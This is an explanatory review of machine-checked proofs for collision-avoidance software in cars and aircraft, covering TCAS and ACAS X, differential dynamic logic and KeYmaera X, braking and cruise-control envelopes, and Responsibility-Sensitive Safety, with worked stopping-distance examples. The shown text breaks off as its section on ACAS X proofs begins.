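# Machine-checked proofs of collision-avoidance software for cars and aircraft: what they cover and what they leave out

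## Collision-avoidance software and the idea of a machine-checked proof

Collision-avoidance software is the part of a vehicle's control system that detects possible collisions and either acts to prevent them or tells a human how to. In cars, it runs automatic emergency braking and forms a layer of self-driving systems. In airliners, it runs a cockpit device that instructs the pilots to climb or descend. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof that a computer program has verified step by step. Researchers have produced such proofs for both cars and aircraft. They nearly always write a mathematical model of the vehicle and its controller, prove that the modeled vehicle never collides, and then try to show that the real vehicle behaves like the model.

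### What the software does in a car

Engineers have traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of four modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and velocities, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Automatic emergency braking is a much shorter chain. It estimates the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and applies the brakes when the driver has left too little room.

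The division between perception, planning and control matters for proof because planning and control use quantities that can be written as mathematics, such as distance, speed and braking force. Perception has to recognise pedestrians in an image, and nobody has a formula for that, so a theorem about a car almost always assumes that perception has reported the surroundings correctly, or within some stated error.

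The boundaries between modules are less clear in newer systems. Modules that engineers tune separately may optimise things the planner has little use for, so the designs in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) train the stages together for the final driving behaviour. The modular design is still widespread in industry, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). If one neural network turns camera images straight into a trajectory, there may be no intermediate list of objects for a theorem to refer to, and a proof has to be about the output trajectory.

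### What the software does in an aircraft

Collision avoidance is the last of three layers that keep aircraft apart. As Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the first layer is airspace design and flight planning (eastbound traffic flies at odd altitudes, westbound at even ones), and the second is air traffic control or the pilots' own eyes. The collision-avoidance system acts mainly in the final minute before a possible impact, independently of controllers on the ground.

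Airliners today must carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, reads their altitude from the replies and works out their range from how long the replies take. A traffic alert warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. To choose one, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation, which is 400 ft in Katz and colleagues' worked example. When both aircraft carry the system, the one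 with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb".

In simulations cited in the same review, collision risk fell by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had TCAS, and by a factor of about 62 when both had it and both crews complied. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic control instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

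TCAS is also hard to modify. Its logic consists of many if-then rules, and a small change to one can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict. As traffic grew denser, the system produced more nuisance alerts, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to fund a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X).

ACAS X replaces the rules with a score table. Its designers describe an encounter by a few numbers, which for vertical advisories are the relative altitude, the climb rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. An optimiser then works backwards from the moment of collision and computes the expected score of each possible advisory in each situation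 in a grid. In flight, the software looks up the current situation, averages over its uncertainty about where the other aircraft is, and issues the advisory with the best score. A manufacturer changes the logic by loading a new table.

The letters after the X mark variants for different aircraft. ACAS Xa directly replaces TCAS II and uses the same vertical advisories. ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft, which often climb poorly, so it adds instructions to turn. RTCA (2024), the US body that drafts these standards, dates the Xu standard to December 2020. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, with or without a crew. TCAS II has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which matter little for an airliner but are a severe limitation for a helicopter, as Rorie (2023) points out. Katz and colleagues cite the January 2025 collision of a regional jet with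 an Army helicopter over Washington as evidence that Xr is needed, since TCAS performed as intended in that accident. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on the draft Xr standard until 4 May 2026.

### How far testing goes

Accidents are so rare that it is hard to find out whether such a system is safe by running it and counting them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out what this means for cars, and the industry has faced their argument ever since.

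American drivers in 2013 caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a driverless car has exactly that death rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Fn). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the car is no worse has to drive until a clean record would be only 5% likely for a car at the human rate. That gives

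n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. The fatality rate for human drivers has hardly changed since that estimate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which makes the required distance 272 million miles.

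This version of the question requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that a car is 20% better than human drivers. Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well. The argument therefore concerns deaths, and it was strongest when Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Driverless fleets have since driven far more.

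Developers also change the software all the time, and a larger fleet does not solve that problem. The calculation assumes a fixed vehicle with one failure rate, so on a strict reading every change restarts the count, because the old miles were driven by a different program. In practice nobody is that strict, and miles from a similar version are surely worth something. But how much they are worth is a judgement about the change, which the statistics cannot provide. Kalra and Paddock note that as the cars improve, it will take many millions of miles to verify each change in performance.

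Aircraft systems are also hard to validate by testing. Developers rate them by the risk of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues observe that if such an event has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Developers can bias the simulation towards dangerous encounters and correct for the bias afterwards, but this still covers only a sample of the possible encounters. Flight tests cover far fewer. The two main development campaigns for ACAS Xa flew a total of 279 scripted encounters.

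Testing every possible situation is not feasible either. In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues consider a system with seven variables, each with a thousand possible values. That makes 10²¹ cases, which would take a computer checking a billion a second some 32,000 years. Seven variables is realistic, since the turning advisories of ACAS X depend on range, bearing, relative heading, two speeds, the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation. The real table uses a far coarser grid than a thousand steps per variable, but checking every grid point would still leave out the infinitely many situations between them.

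### Proof assistants and hybrid systems

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, just as a few lines of school algebra can establish a fact about all numbers. But proofs about control software are long, dull and full of separate cases, and people make mistakes in them. Proof assistants are programs designed to catch these mistakes. People or tools write a proof in the program, and a small core checks every step. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), PVS and Lean are general-purpose proof assistants.

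The user states the theorem in a formal language and then builds the proof, either by hand or by calling search procedures that try many steps automatically. Each step has to be an instance of an axiom or rule built into the core. A bug in a search procedure can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the core still checks whatever the procedure finds. Much of the work on cars and aircraft uses the proof assistant KeYmaera X. Its co-developer Platzer (2025) reports in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that its core is a few thousand lines of code. Researchers have also checked the logic behind that core in Isabelle and in Coq. The core calls outside programs for arithmetic, so they belong to the trusted base, meaning everything that has to be correct for the proof to count.

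KeYmaera X works on hybrid systems, which are models that combine step-by-step control decisions with continuous motion. In a braking car, for example, a computer decides to brake at some instant, and the car's position and speed then follow a differential equation until the computer decides again. The model needs both parts because the proof is about the control decisions, and whether they stop the car in time depends on its motion.

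Differential dynamic logic, dL for short, has a compact notation for such models.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a := −b | set the acceleration to −b |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
| α; β | do α, then β |
| α ∪ β | do α or β, with no control over which |
| α* | repeat α any number of times |
| {x′ = v, v′ = a & Q} | let position x and speed v evolve for any length of time while Q holds |
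| [α]φ | φ is true after every run of α |

The choice without control seems odd to programmers, and it is the most important one. If a modeller does not know whether the car ahead will brake or accelerate, the model includes both options, and the proof must hold for both.

### Reading a theorem in dL

Nearly every safety theorem in this logic has the shape ψ → [α]φ. In words: if the assumptions ψ hold at the start, then after every run of controller and motion α, the safety property φ holds. Platzer's smallest example is a car with two gears, both of which slow it down:

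b > 0 ∧ A < 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v² ≤ 2(−A)(m − x) → [(a := A ∪ a := −b); {x′ = v, v′ = a}] x ≤ m

Here m is a point on the road that the car must not pass, such as a stop line. A car at speed v that brakes with deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the two inequalities on the left mean that the car has room to stop in either gear. The box contains the model, in which the car picks one gear and then moves for any length of time. The property is x ≤ m, which means that the car has not passed the line.

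The proof breaks the box formula into simpler statements. One axiom splits the sequence into its two steps, and another turns the choice of gear into a separate claim for each gear. A third replaces the differential equation with its solution, which leaves an algebraic claim for the second gear, that −(b/2)t² + vt + x ≤ m for every time t ≥ 0. The left side peaks at t = v/b, where it equals x + v²/2b, which is at most m by the assumption about stopping distance. The same calculation proves the claim for the other gear.

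Readers should check the assumptions, the model and the property in any theorem about collision-avoidance software, because each can be weaker than it appears.

The assumptions behind a proof can be false in practice. If the value of b comes from tests on dry asphalt, the theorem remains true on ice but no longer applies to the car, which can't brake that hard. Similarly, a theorem that assumes both pilots obey their advisories would not have covered the Überlingen collision, in which one crew did not, however carefully the proof was checked.

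The model can leave things out. In the two-gear example, nothing keeps the car still once it has stopped, so under constant deceleration the equations make it reverse. The theorem still holds, because a reversing car does not pass the line, but the model does not include people behind the car. Ghorbal and colleagues acknowledge larger omissions in their case study, in which two aircraft avoid each other by turning. Both aircraft stay at one altitude, and the model has no wind or sensor error.

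The proved property can be narrower than the word "safe" suggests. In the aircraft study, it is that the distance between the two aircraft always stays above a bound p. This is sensible, but it doesn't require either aircraft to arrive anywhere, and a car that never moves satisfies most safety properties. The box operator also covers only runs that exist, so a model whose tests reject every possible action can satisfy its theorem trivially. dL has a second operator, ⟨α⟩φ, which states that at least one run reaches φ, and a careful modeller also proves a claim of this kind.

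### Invariants and control envelopes

A real controller makes decisions repeatedly, perhaps many times a second, throughout the journey. A proof cannot follow each round separately, so it uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true through every control step and all motion between steps.

A proof usually needs a stronger condition than the safety property itself. A car at position x, one metre short of a line at m and moving at 30 metres per second, satisfies x ≤ m but cannot brake in time to stay behind the line. The condition that works is that the car can still stop in time, or v² ≤ 2b(m − x), where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. This condition implies x ≤ m, and braking preserves it. While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate −2bv and −2b(m − x) changes at the rate +2bv. These rates cancel, so v² − 2b(m − x) stays constant, and if it was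 zero or less before, it remains so.

That argument works without solving the differential equation, which is the technique's main advantage. Most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write down. For two turning aircraft a formula does exist, but it contains sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide all questions in arithmetic that includes them. Ghorbal and colleagues instead used a program to find functions of the two flight paths that stay constant during the turn, and derived the safe turn rates from those functions.

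Platzer's second version lets the car accelerate as well as brake. It adds a reaction time T, the longest interval between decisions, and permits acceleration A only if a test succeeds. Platzer leaves the test abstract, but to preserve the invariant, it must ensure that the car can still stop after accelerating for the full time T.

(v + AT)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vT − AT²/2)

With v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the car needs 33 metres to stop if it brakes immediately, and 47 metres if it first accelerates for half a second. If it is more than 47 metres from the line, it may accelerate or brake. Between 33 and 47 metres, it has to brake.

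Such a rule is a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each situation. A real controller may choose any action inside it, whether for comfort, speed or any other reason. The aircraft model of Ghorbal and colleagues has the same form, (pilot; ?monitor; evolve)*. The pilot proposes any turn rate, the test rejects the unsafe ones, the aircraft fly on, and the cycle repeats. If no turn rate passes, the system has reached its operational limit, and the theorem does not cover what happens next.

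The envelope is also the best way for proof to address the restarting mile count. A developer can replace the whole planner without invalidating the theorem, because the theorem doesn't depend on which safe action the planner chooses. The new planner only has to stay inside the envelope, and software in the vehicle can check that during driving. Perception errors can violate the theorem's assumptions, so miles driven are still needed as evidence about them.

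### Other ways of checking

Theorem proving is one of several methods called "formal verification", and it is not the most common. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found model checking in 130 and theorem proving in 18, although the number using theorem proving has risen in recent years.

A model checker is a program that exhaustively explores the states of a model. It needs little human help, and when a property fails, it can return a counterexample, a concrete situation that violates the property. Model checking is limited by state-space explosion, the multiplication of states that produced the 10²¹ above. Azaiez and colleagues suspect that this is why more researchers now use theorem provers alongside model checkers.

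Reachability analysis handles continuous motion numerically. It starts from a region of possible positions and speeds, computes a set containing every state the system could reach, and checks that the set includes no unsafe states. It too is fairly automatic, but according to Platzer, users have to choose step sizes and time horizons by hand and usually get useful results only from small starting regions over a fixed length of time.

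Theorem proving manipulates symbols, so the two-gear proof holds for every braking force b and every line m, for journeys of any length. For ACAS X, this let a single page of dL replace half a trillion cases. But verification of hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no program can do all of it unaided, and for hard problems a person has to supply the invariant.

Testing samples individual runs, so it can reveal a fault but cannot show that there are none. Its one advantage over the other methods is that it can run the real code on real hardware, with the actual tyres on the actual road. Ghorbal and colleagues, who build provers, describe formal methods as complementing testing and simulation, not replacing them.

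## Proofs about cars: safe distance, cruise control and traffic rules

Almost every safety proof about a car includes a calculation of its stopping distance. In the simplest case, the car drives along a straight lane towards a stationary obstacle, and the whole argument fits on a page. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a harder version for wheeled robots that also steer.

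### A braking proof in full

Let v be the car's speed and d its distance from the obstacle. The controller decides at least once every T seconds, and it has three options: brake at rate B, accelerate at rate A, or, if the car is standing still, stay there. It may accelerate only if d is at least some safe gap G, which the proof has to find. In dL, one round of the model is

((a := −B) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?d ≥ G; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}

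and a star around the whole line repeats it any number of times. The condition v ≥ 0 makes a braking car stop, where the two-gear car of the earlier example rolled backwards. The clock t gives the controller its next turn within T seconds. Braking has no test in front of it, so the car may always brake. The theorem states that if v² ≤ 2Bd at the start, then d ≥ 0 after any number of rounds.

The starting condition also serves as the invariant, as it did for the stop line, and each of the three options has to preserve it. Standing still changes neither v nor d, and braking keeps the margin 2Bd − v² constant, as the earlier calculation showed. Accelerating for T seconds raises the speed to v + AT and uses up vT + AT²/2 of the distance, which shrinks the margin. The car therefore needs the test from Platzer's second version, which asks whether it could still stop afterwards. Solved for the distance,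 the test is

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The right-hand side grows with T, so a car whose controller gets its next turn sooner is safe as well. The last term multiplies out to v²/(2B) + (A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv), and collecting terms gives the safe gap

G = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the car covers if it waits one more cycle before braking, plus the extra braking distance for the speed gained. With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the terms are 33.3 m and 2.7 m, and the gap is 36.0 m.

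Mitsch and colleagues use the same formula for robots moving along curves. Their proof encloses each curved path in a square around the robot's last position, which avoids solving the equations for the curve. As a result, a robot may overestimate the room it needs by a factor of up to √2.

Finding the right test is often harder than proving it correct. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reports that most first designs are wrong and need repair before a proof goes through, and it presents a tool that derives such tests automatically. Its simplest example is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track. An engineer supplies the train's motion and its two actions, and leaves the conditions blank. The tool first simplifies the problem using the fact that if braking forever does not stop the train in time, nothing will. From that it computes the invariant, and then the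 test for acceleration, which is G before its terms are collected.

### The same car on a slippery road

Suppose that the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s². At 36.0 m the test passes and the car accelerates for a tenth of a second. It covers 2.0 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, with 34.0 m left. It then brakes as hard as the road allows and arrives at the obstacle with speed

√(20.2² − 2 · 4 · 34.0) ≈ 11.7 m/s,

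or about 42 km/h. The theorem is still true, since it concerns cars that brake at 6 m/s², and every test in the software came out as the designers intended. A monitor that compared the actual deceleration with B would notice the discrepancy only once the car was braking, by which time it is too late to avoid the crash.

If the controller assumes a braking rate B but the road allows only a lower rate b, the car hits the obstacle at 20.2 · √(1 − b/B) metres per second. If B is only 10 percent too high, the impact speed is still about 6 m/s, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

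The repair needs no new proof, because the theorem holds for any positive B. The gap grows to 53.0 m with B = 4 m/s², and to 206 m on ice, where B might be 1 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which the brakes deliver an unknown fraction of the deceleration the controller commands. The fraction may change at every control cycle, so the robot can accelerate on good ground and then brake on slippery ground. The proof needs only a lower limit for the fraction, but that limit must be known before the robot sets off.

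### Adaptive cruise control

A car that follows another has more room to stop than the braking formula allows for, because the car ahead also needs distance to stop. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, uses this extra room. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves a version of it safe in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

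The lead car may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow, at any moment. The follower may accelerate only if, after one more control cycle, it could still stop behind the leader, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The required gap is therefore G minus the leader's shortest stopping distance. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the leader can brake at 8 m/s², that distance is 25.0 m, and the required gap falls from 36.0 m to 11.0 m.

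The proof extends from two cars to a lane with any number of cars because each car has to satisfy the condition only towards its neighbours. A car may enter another lane only where the distances to its new neighbours are safe. According to Loos's summary, *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, this was the first machine-checked proof of cruise control to cover a whole highway with any number of cars. The proof assumes straight lanes and no junctions.

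Cars that exchange data by radio need less guesswork about each other, but messages get lost. The cycle time T is then the longest wait between updates. If the car in the worked example can go a full second without an update, the gap it needs to a stationary obstacle rises from 36.0 m to 61.3 m. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers*, studied the choice of timeout. A longer timeout makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but it lowers the acceleration that the car can safely use meanwhile. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) addresses the same problem in dL, with a control envelope and an invariant designed for lost messages.

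Others have built on the basic model. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* starts from an abstract safe design and proves in KeYmaera that a more detailed controller refines it, so that engineers can tune the details for fuel economy or comfort. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), a separate program chooses the car's actions, and the hybrid model covers its motion.

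### Robots among moving obstacles

Once obstacles can move, "safe" becomes hard to define, because a moving obstacle can hit even a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues formalise four definitions. The gaps below apply their formulas to the car in the worked example, for obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, brake at 2 m/s² or more and react within a second.

| Notion | What the robot guarantees | Required gap |
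|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle that stands still | 36.0 m |
| Passive safety | It is standing still if a collision happens | 42.9 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to stop | 45.9 m |
| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe towards everything in its field of view, and can stop before leaving the area it has seen | 42.9 m to visible obstacles |

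Under passive safety, a robot counts as safe even if it stops in the path of an oncoming vehicle that can no longer avoid it. The friendly version rules this out, but its proof is harder because it must show that the obstacle has at least one way to stop, as well as that every action of the robot is harmless. Orientation safety suits roads with lanes, where drivers are responsible for what lies ahead of them but not for cars approaching from behind.

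The same work extends passive safety to errors in measured position and speed, to obstacles that act between the robot's decisions, and to any number of obstacles with different top speeds. The formula includes a bound on each sensor error, so if the position may be off by 0.5 m, the required gap grows by 0.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can reach a waypoint on a straight lane without overshooting it, and that it has a way to cross an intersection that an obstacle also passes through. These proofs have to restrict the obstacle's behavior, because an obstacle that kept moving into the robot's way could block it forever.

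Recent work on robots uses other tools and does not involve lanes or junctions. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model checker that runs inside the robot's own code and plans several steps ahead around obstacles. The method assumes that the surroundings do not move, and its supporting proofs are informal. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses a checker that accepts a planned movement only if it can verify the whole path, the braking and a final stop inside the goal. At a tolerance of 5 cm, the planner certified 61 of 139 tasks drawn from floor plans within 15 seconds, compared with 44 for a simpler planner. The other 78 may still be possible, but the checker found no certificate for them in time. The guarantee rests on six assumptions, including that the real braking stays within the stated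 limits.

### Swerving

A driver who is too close to stop can sometimes still steer around the obstacle, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. A car that must move 2 m sideways and can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² needs 0.82 seconds to do so. At 20 m/s, it travels 16.3 m in that time, whereas braking at the same rate takes 33.3 m. At 10 m/s, swerving and braking need about the same distance.

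The sums are easy, but proving that a swerve is safe is harder than proving that braking is safe, because the car moves in two dimensions and because tyres that push the car sideways have less grip left for braking. Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin published KeYmaera X proofs about swerving cars in 2020, for a swerve alone and for a swerve combined with braking. A swerve also needs empty space next to the obstacle, and a theorem about one car and one obstacle leaves out the cyclist in the next lane. That is probably the main reason most proofs about cars use only the brakes.

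### Traffic rules in Isabelle

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance, but the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes, does not define that distance. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff defined it in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They listed the possible orderings of the points where the two cars start and stop, and identified those that rule out a collision. From these they derived lower bounds on the gap between the cars and built a checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle.

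The list of cases matters because comparing stopping points is not always enough to rule out a collision. For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 32 m behind a lorry travelling at 10 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² while the lorry brakes at 2 m/s². The car needs 56.25 m to stop and the lorry needs 25 m, so the car's stopping point is 0.75 m behind the lorry's. But the car would gain 33.3 m on the lorry before their speeds matched, which is more than the 32 m gap, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving. Comparing stopping points is valid only when the follower's assumed braking is no stronger than the leader's.

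*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), by Rizaldi and a larger group, goes beyond the single-lane distance rule to cover overtaking, which takes at least two lanes. The group first wrote the rules as logical formulas over phrases such as "maintains a safe distance", then replaced each phrase with a condition on positions, speeds and accelerations. Isabelle generates code that checks recorded driving against the resulting formulas.

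The planner in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by Rizaldi, Immler, Schürmann and Althoff, builds a journey from a library of short manoeuvres and a list of which manoeuvre may follow which. The Isabelle proofs show that rounding errors cannot make an unsafe plan look safe, and that the plan meets a goal stated in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens always or eventually. The result still depends on Isabelle being correct and on the model of the car and its surroundings being accurate.

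### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The proofs so far came from universities, but the best-known set of rules came from Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary that makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They begin with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy highway. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, so they promise only that a car following RSS will not cause a collision.

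Five common-sense rules stand behind the mathematics. A driver should not hit the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on the right of way, should take care where the view is limited, and should avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum distance behind a car in the same lane is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + a_acc ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 a_min) − v_f²/(2 a_max)}.

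Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a_acc during that time and then brakes by at least a_min, while the front car brakes by at most a_max. With v_f = 0 and ρ = T, the formula is the worked gap G, so RSS and the cruise-control proof give the same distance. The lorry example applies to both, because the RSS proof assumes that a_min is smaller than a_max.

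When the distance falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous, and RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a_min or harder until the distance is safe again. A car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than a_max and does not reverse.

Sideways movement has its own safe distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both the sideways and lengthwise distances are too short. The cars must then respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. For example, if one of two cars driving side by side drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting. At junctions, the car on the minor road must be able to stop before it enters the major one. A driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

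In RSS, a driver is responsible for a collision if that driver failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pen-and-paper proofs that there are no collisions if every road user complies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports KeYmaera X proofs that the rules for driving in one direction along a lane are safe and optimal. Isabelle users have checked the no-collision claim for several models of motion.

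The RSS guarantee covers only collisions for which the car is responsible, and some of the consequences are uncomfortable. A car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is too close to stop. Nor need it plan for every child who might run out from behind a parked vehicle, because RSS lets drivers make "reasonable assumptions" about the speed of people they can't see. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car to the driver behind it, who was following at the proper distance but now can't stop. Most people would not expect these verdicts from a theorem about safety, though they may well be right in a court, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do present RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care.

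*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats the RSS rules as legal rules and restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, without equations of motion. One can then check whether the obligations have unwanted consequences before engineers choose a braking rate.

### Slopes, friction and measurement errors

The four parameters in the distance formula vary in the physical world. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how RSS is affected when its equations include the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the weather. They concluded that allowing for the worst case can restrict what a car may do far more, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. The most difficult situations are those in which conditions change during hard braking.

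The formula is sensitive because it subtracts one large distance from another. In the earlier worked example, the car drives at 20 m/s behind a leader that is also driving at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s².

| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Level, dry road and exact measurements | 11.0 m |
| Rear car on a 10 percent downhill slope, leader already on the level | 17.8 m |
| Rear car really at 21 m/s and leader at 19 m/s, both measured as 20 m/s | 17.0 m |
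| Rear car on a wet patch (4 m/s²), leader on dry road | 28.0 m |

A car that keeps an 11.0 m gap is therefore well inside the danger zone in each of the last three cases, and nothing prompts its software to brake until the leader does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the parameters of RSS as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If a car assumed that the one in front could stop instantly, traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which may differ for rain, ice and snow. The standard IEEE 2846 has since addressed which assumptions are reasonable. The proofs for ground robots still hold when the effective braking changes from one control cycle to the next, so proofs can account for changing friction as long as someone supplies a minimum value for it.

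The dispute is about that floor. A floor low enough for ice requires a 206 m gap to a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, which would be unacceptable on a dry road. Drivers slow down on ice, which shortens the required gap to 14 m at 5 m/s. But the car has to know that the road is icy before it needs to brake, and it can learn little from its tyres about the available grip until they are close to losing it. A better estimate of friction would help more here than a better proof. Koopman and colleagues extended the RSS equations rather than rejecting them, which is perhaps unsurprising, since Weast worked at Intel and Intel supported the research.

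### Program logics, lanes and junctions

Hasuo's introduction to the subject, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), presents RSS as valuable because it breaks safety down into concrete conditions that can be checked whatever program drives the car. The original rules do not help a car reach its destination, however, and each new road situation needs its own rule and proof.

A car that develops a fault on a highway may have to cross another lane to reach the hard shoulder. If there is a car in that lane, it can merge ahead of that car or behind it. If it only responds properly to danger, it may end up stationary in the fast lane. Hasuo and colleagues worked out rules for this kind of case in their own program logic, differential Floyd–Hoare logic. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) describes that logic as a descendant of dL.

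A statement in this logic has a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a condition that holds at the end, and a safety condition that holds throughout. An engineer can derive a rule by working backwards from a goal, such as being stopped on the shoulder. The engineer computes the states from which the last manoeuvre reaches the goal safely, makes those states the goal of the manoeuvre before it, and repeats this back to the car's current situation. The resulting starting condition is the rule for the whole sequence, and it guarantees that the car reaches the final goal without a collision. Parts of the derivation can be reused in other situations. The assumptions about braking and response times are the same as in RSS.

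Tulcan and colleagues cover more complicated traffic by dividing the road into a grid of cells instead of using precise distances. Their formulas can refer to the cell in front of, behind, or to the left or right of a named vehicle, now or at a later step. For example, they can write that our car stays two cells behind another until the lane on its left is free. A model checker searches the possible movements. They tested the method on following, crossing, overtaking and platoons, and their two improved search methods were exponentially faster than the basic one.

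The grid contains no speeds or braking distances, so a plan that passes may still be impossible for a real car to drive. Tulcan and colleagues suggest that dL or its descendant could be used to prove that a controller carries out the plan safely. They recommend the current tool for offline work such as generating test cases. Work in KeYmaera X has meanwhile extended to learned controllers, as in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

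## Proofs about aircraft: checking the ACAS X advisories

Because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, a proof about two aircraft on converging paths has to show that they pass each other far enough apart. It cannot rely on stopping distances, as the car proofs do.

### Proofs about idealised manoeuvres

The early proofs simplified the problem a good deal. In 1997 Lygeros and Lynch proved by hand that two aircraft with TCAS keep a minimum vertical distance at their closest point. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that this proof assumed one crew had been advised to climb and the other to descend. Sending the two crews in opposite directions is a large part of what TCAS is for, so the proof assumed much of what one would want it to show.

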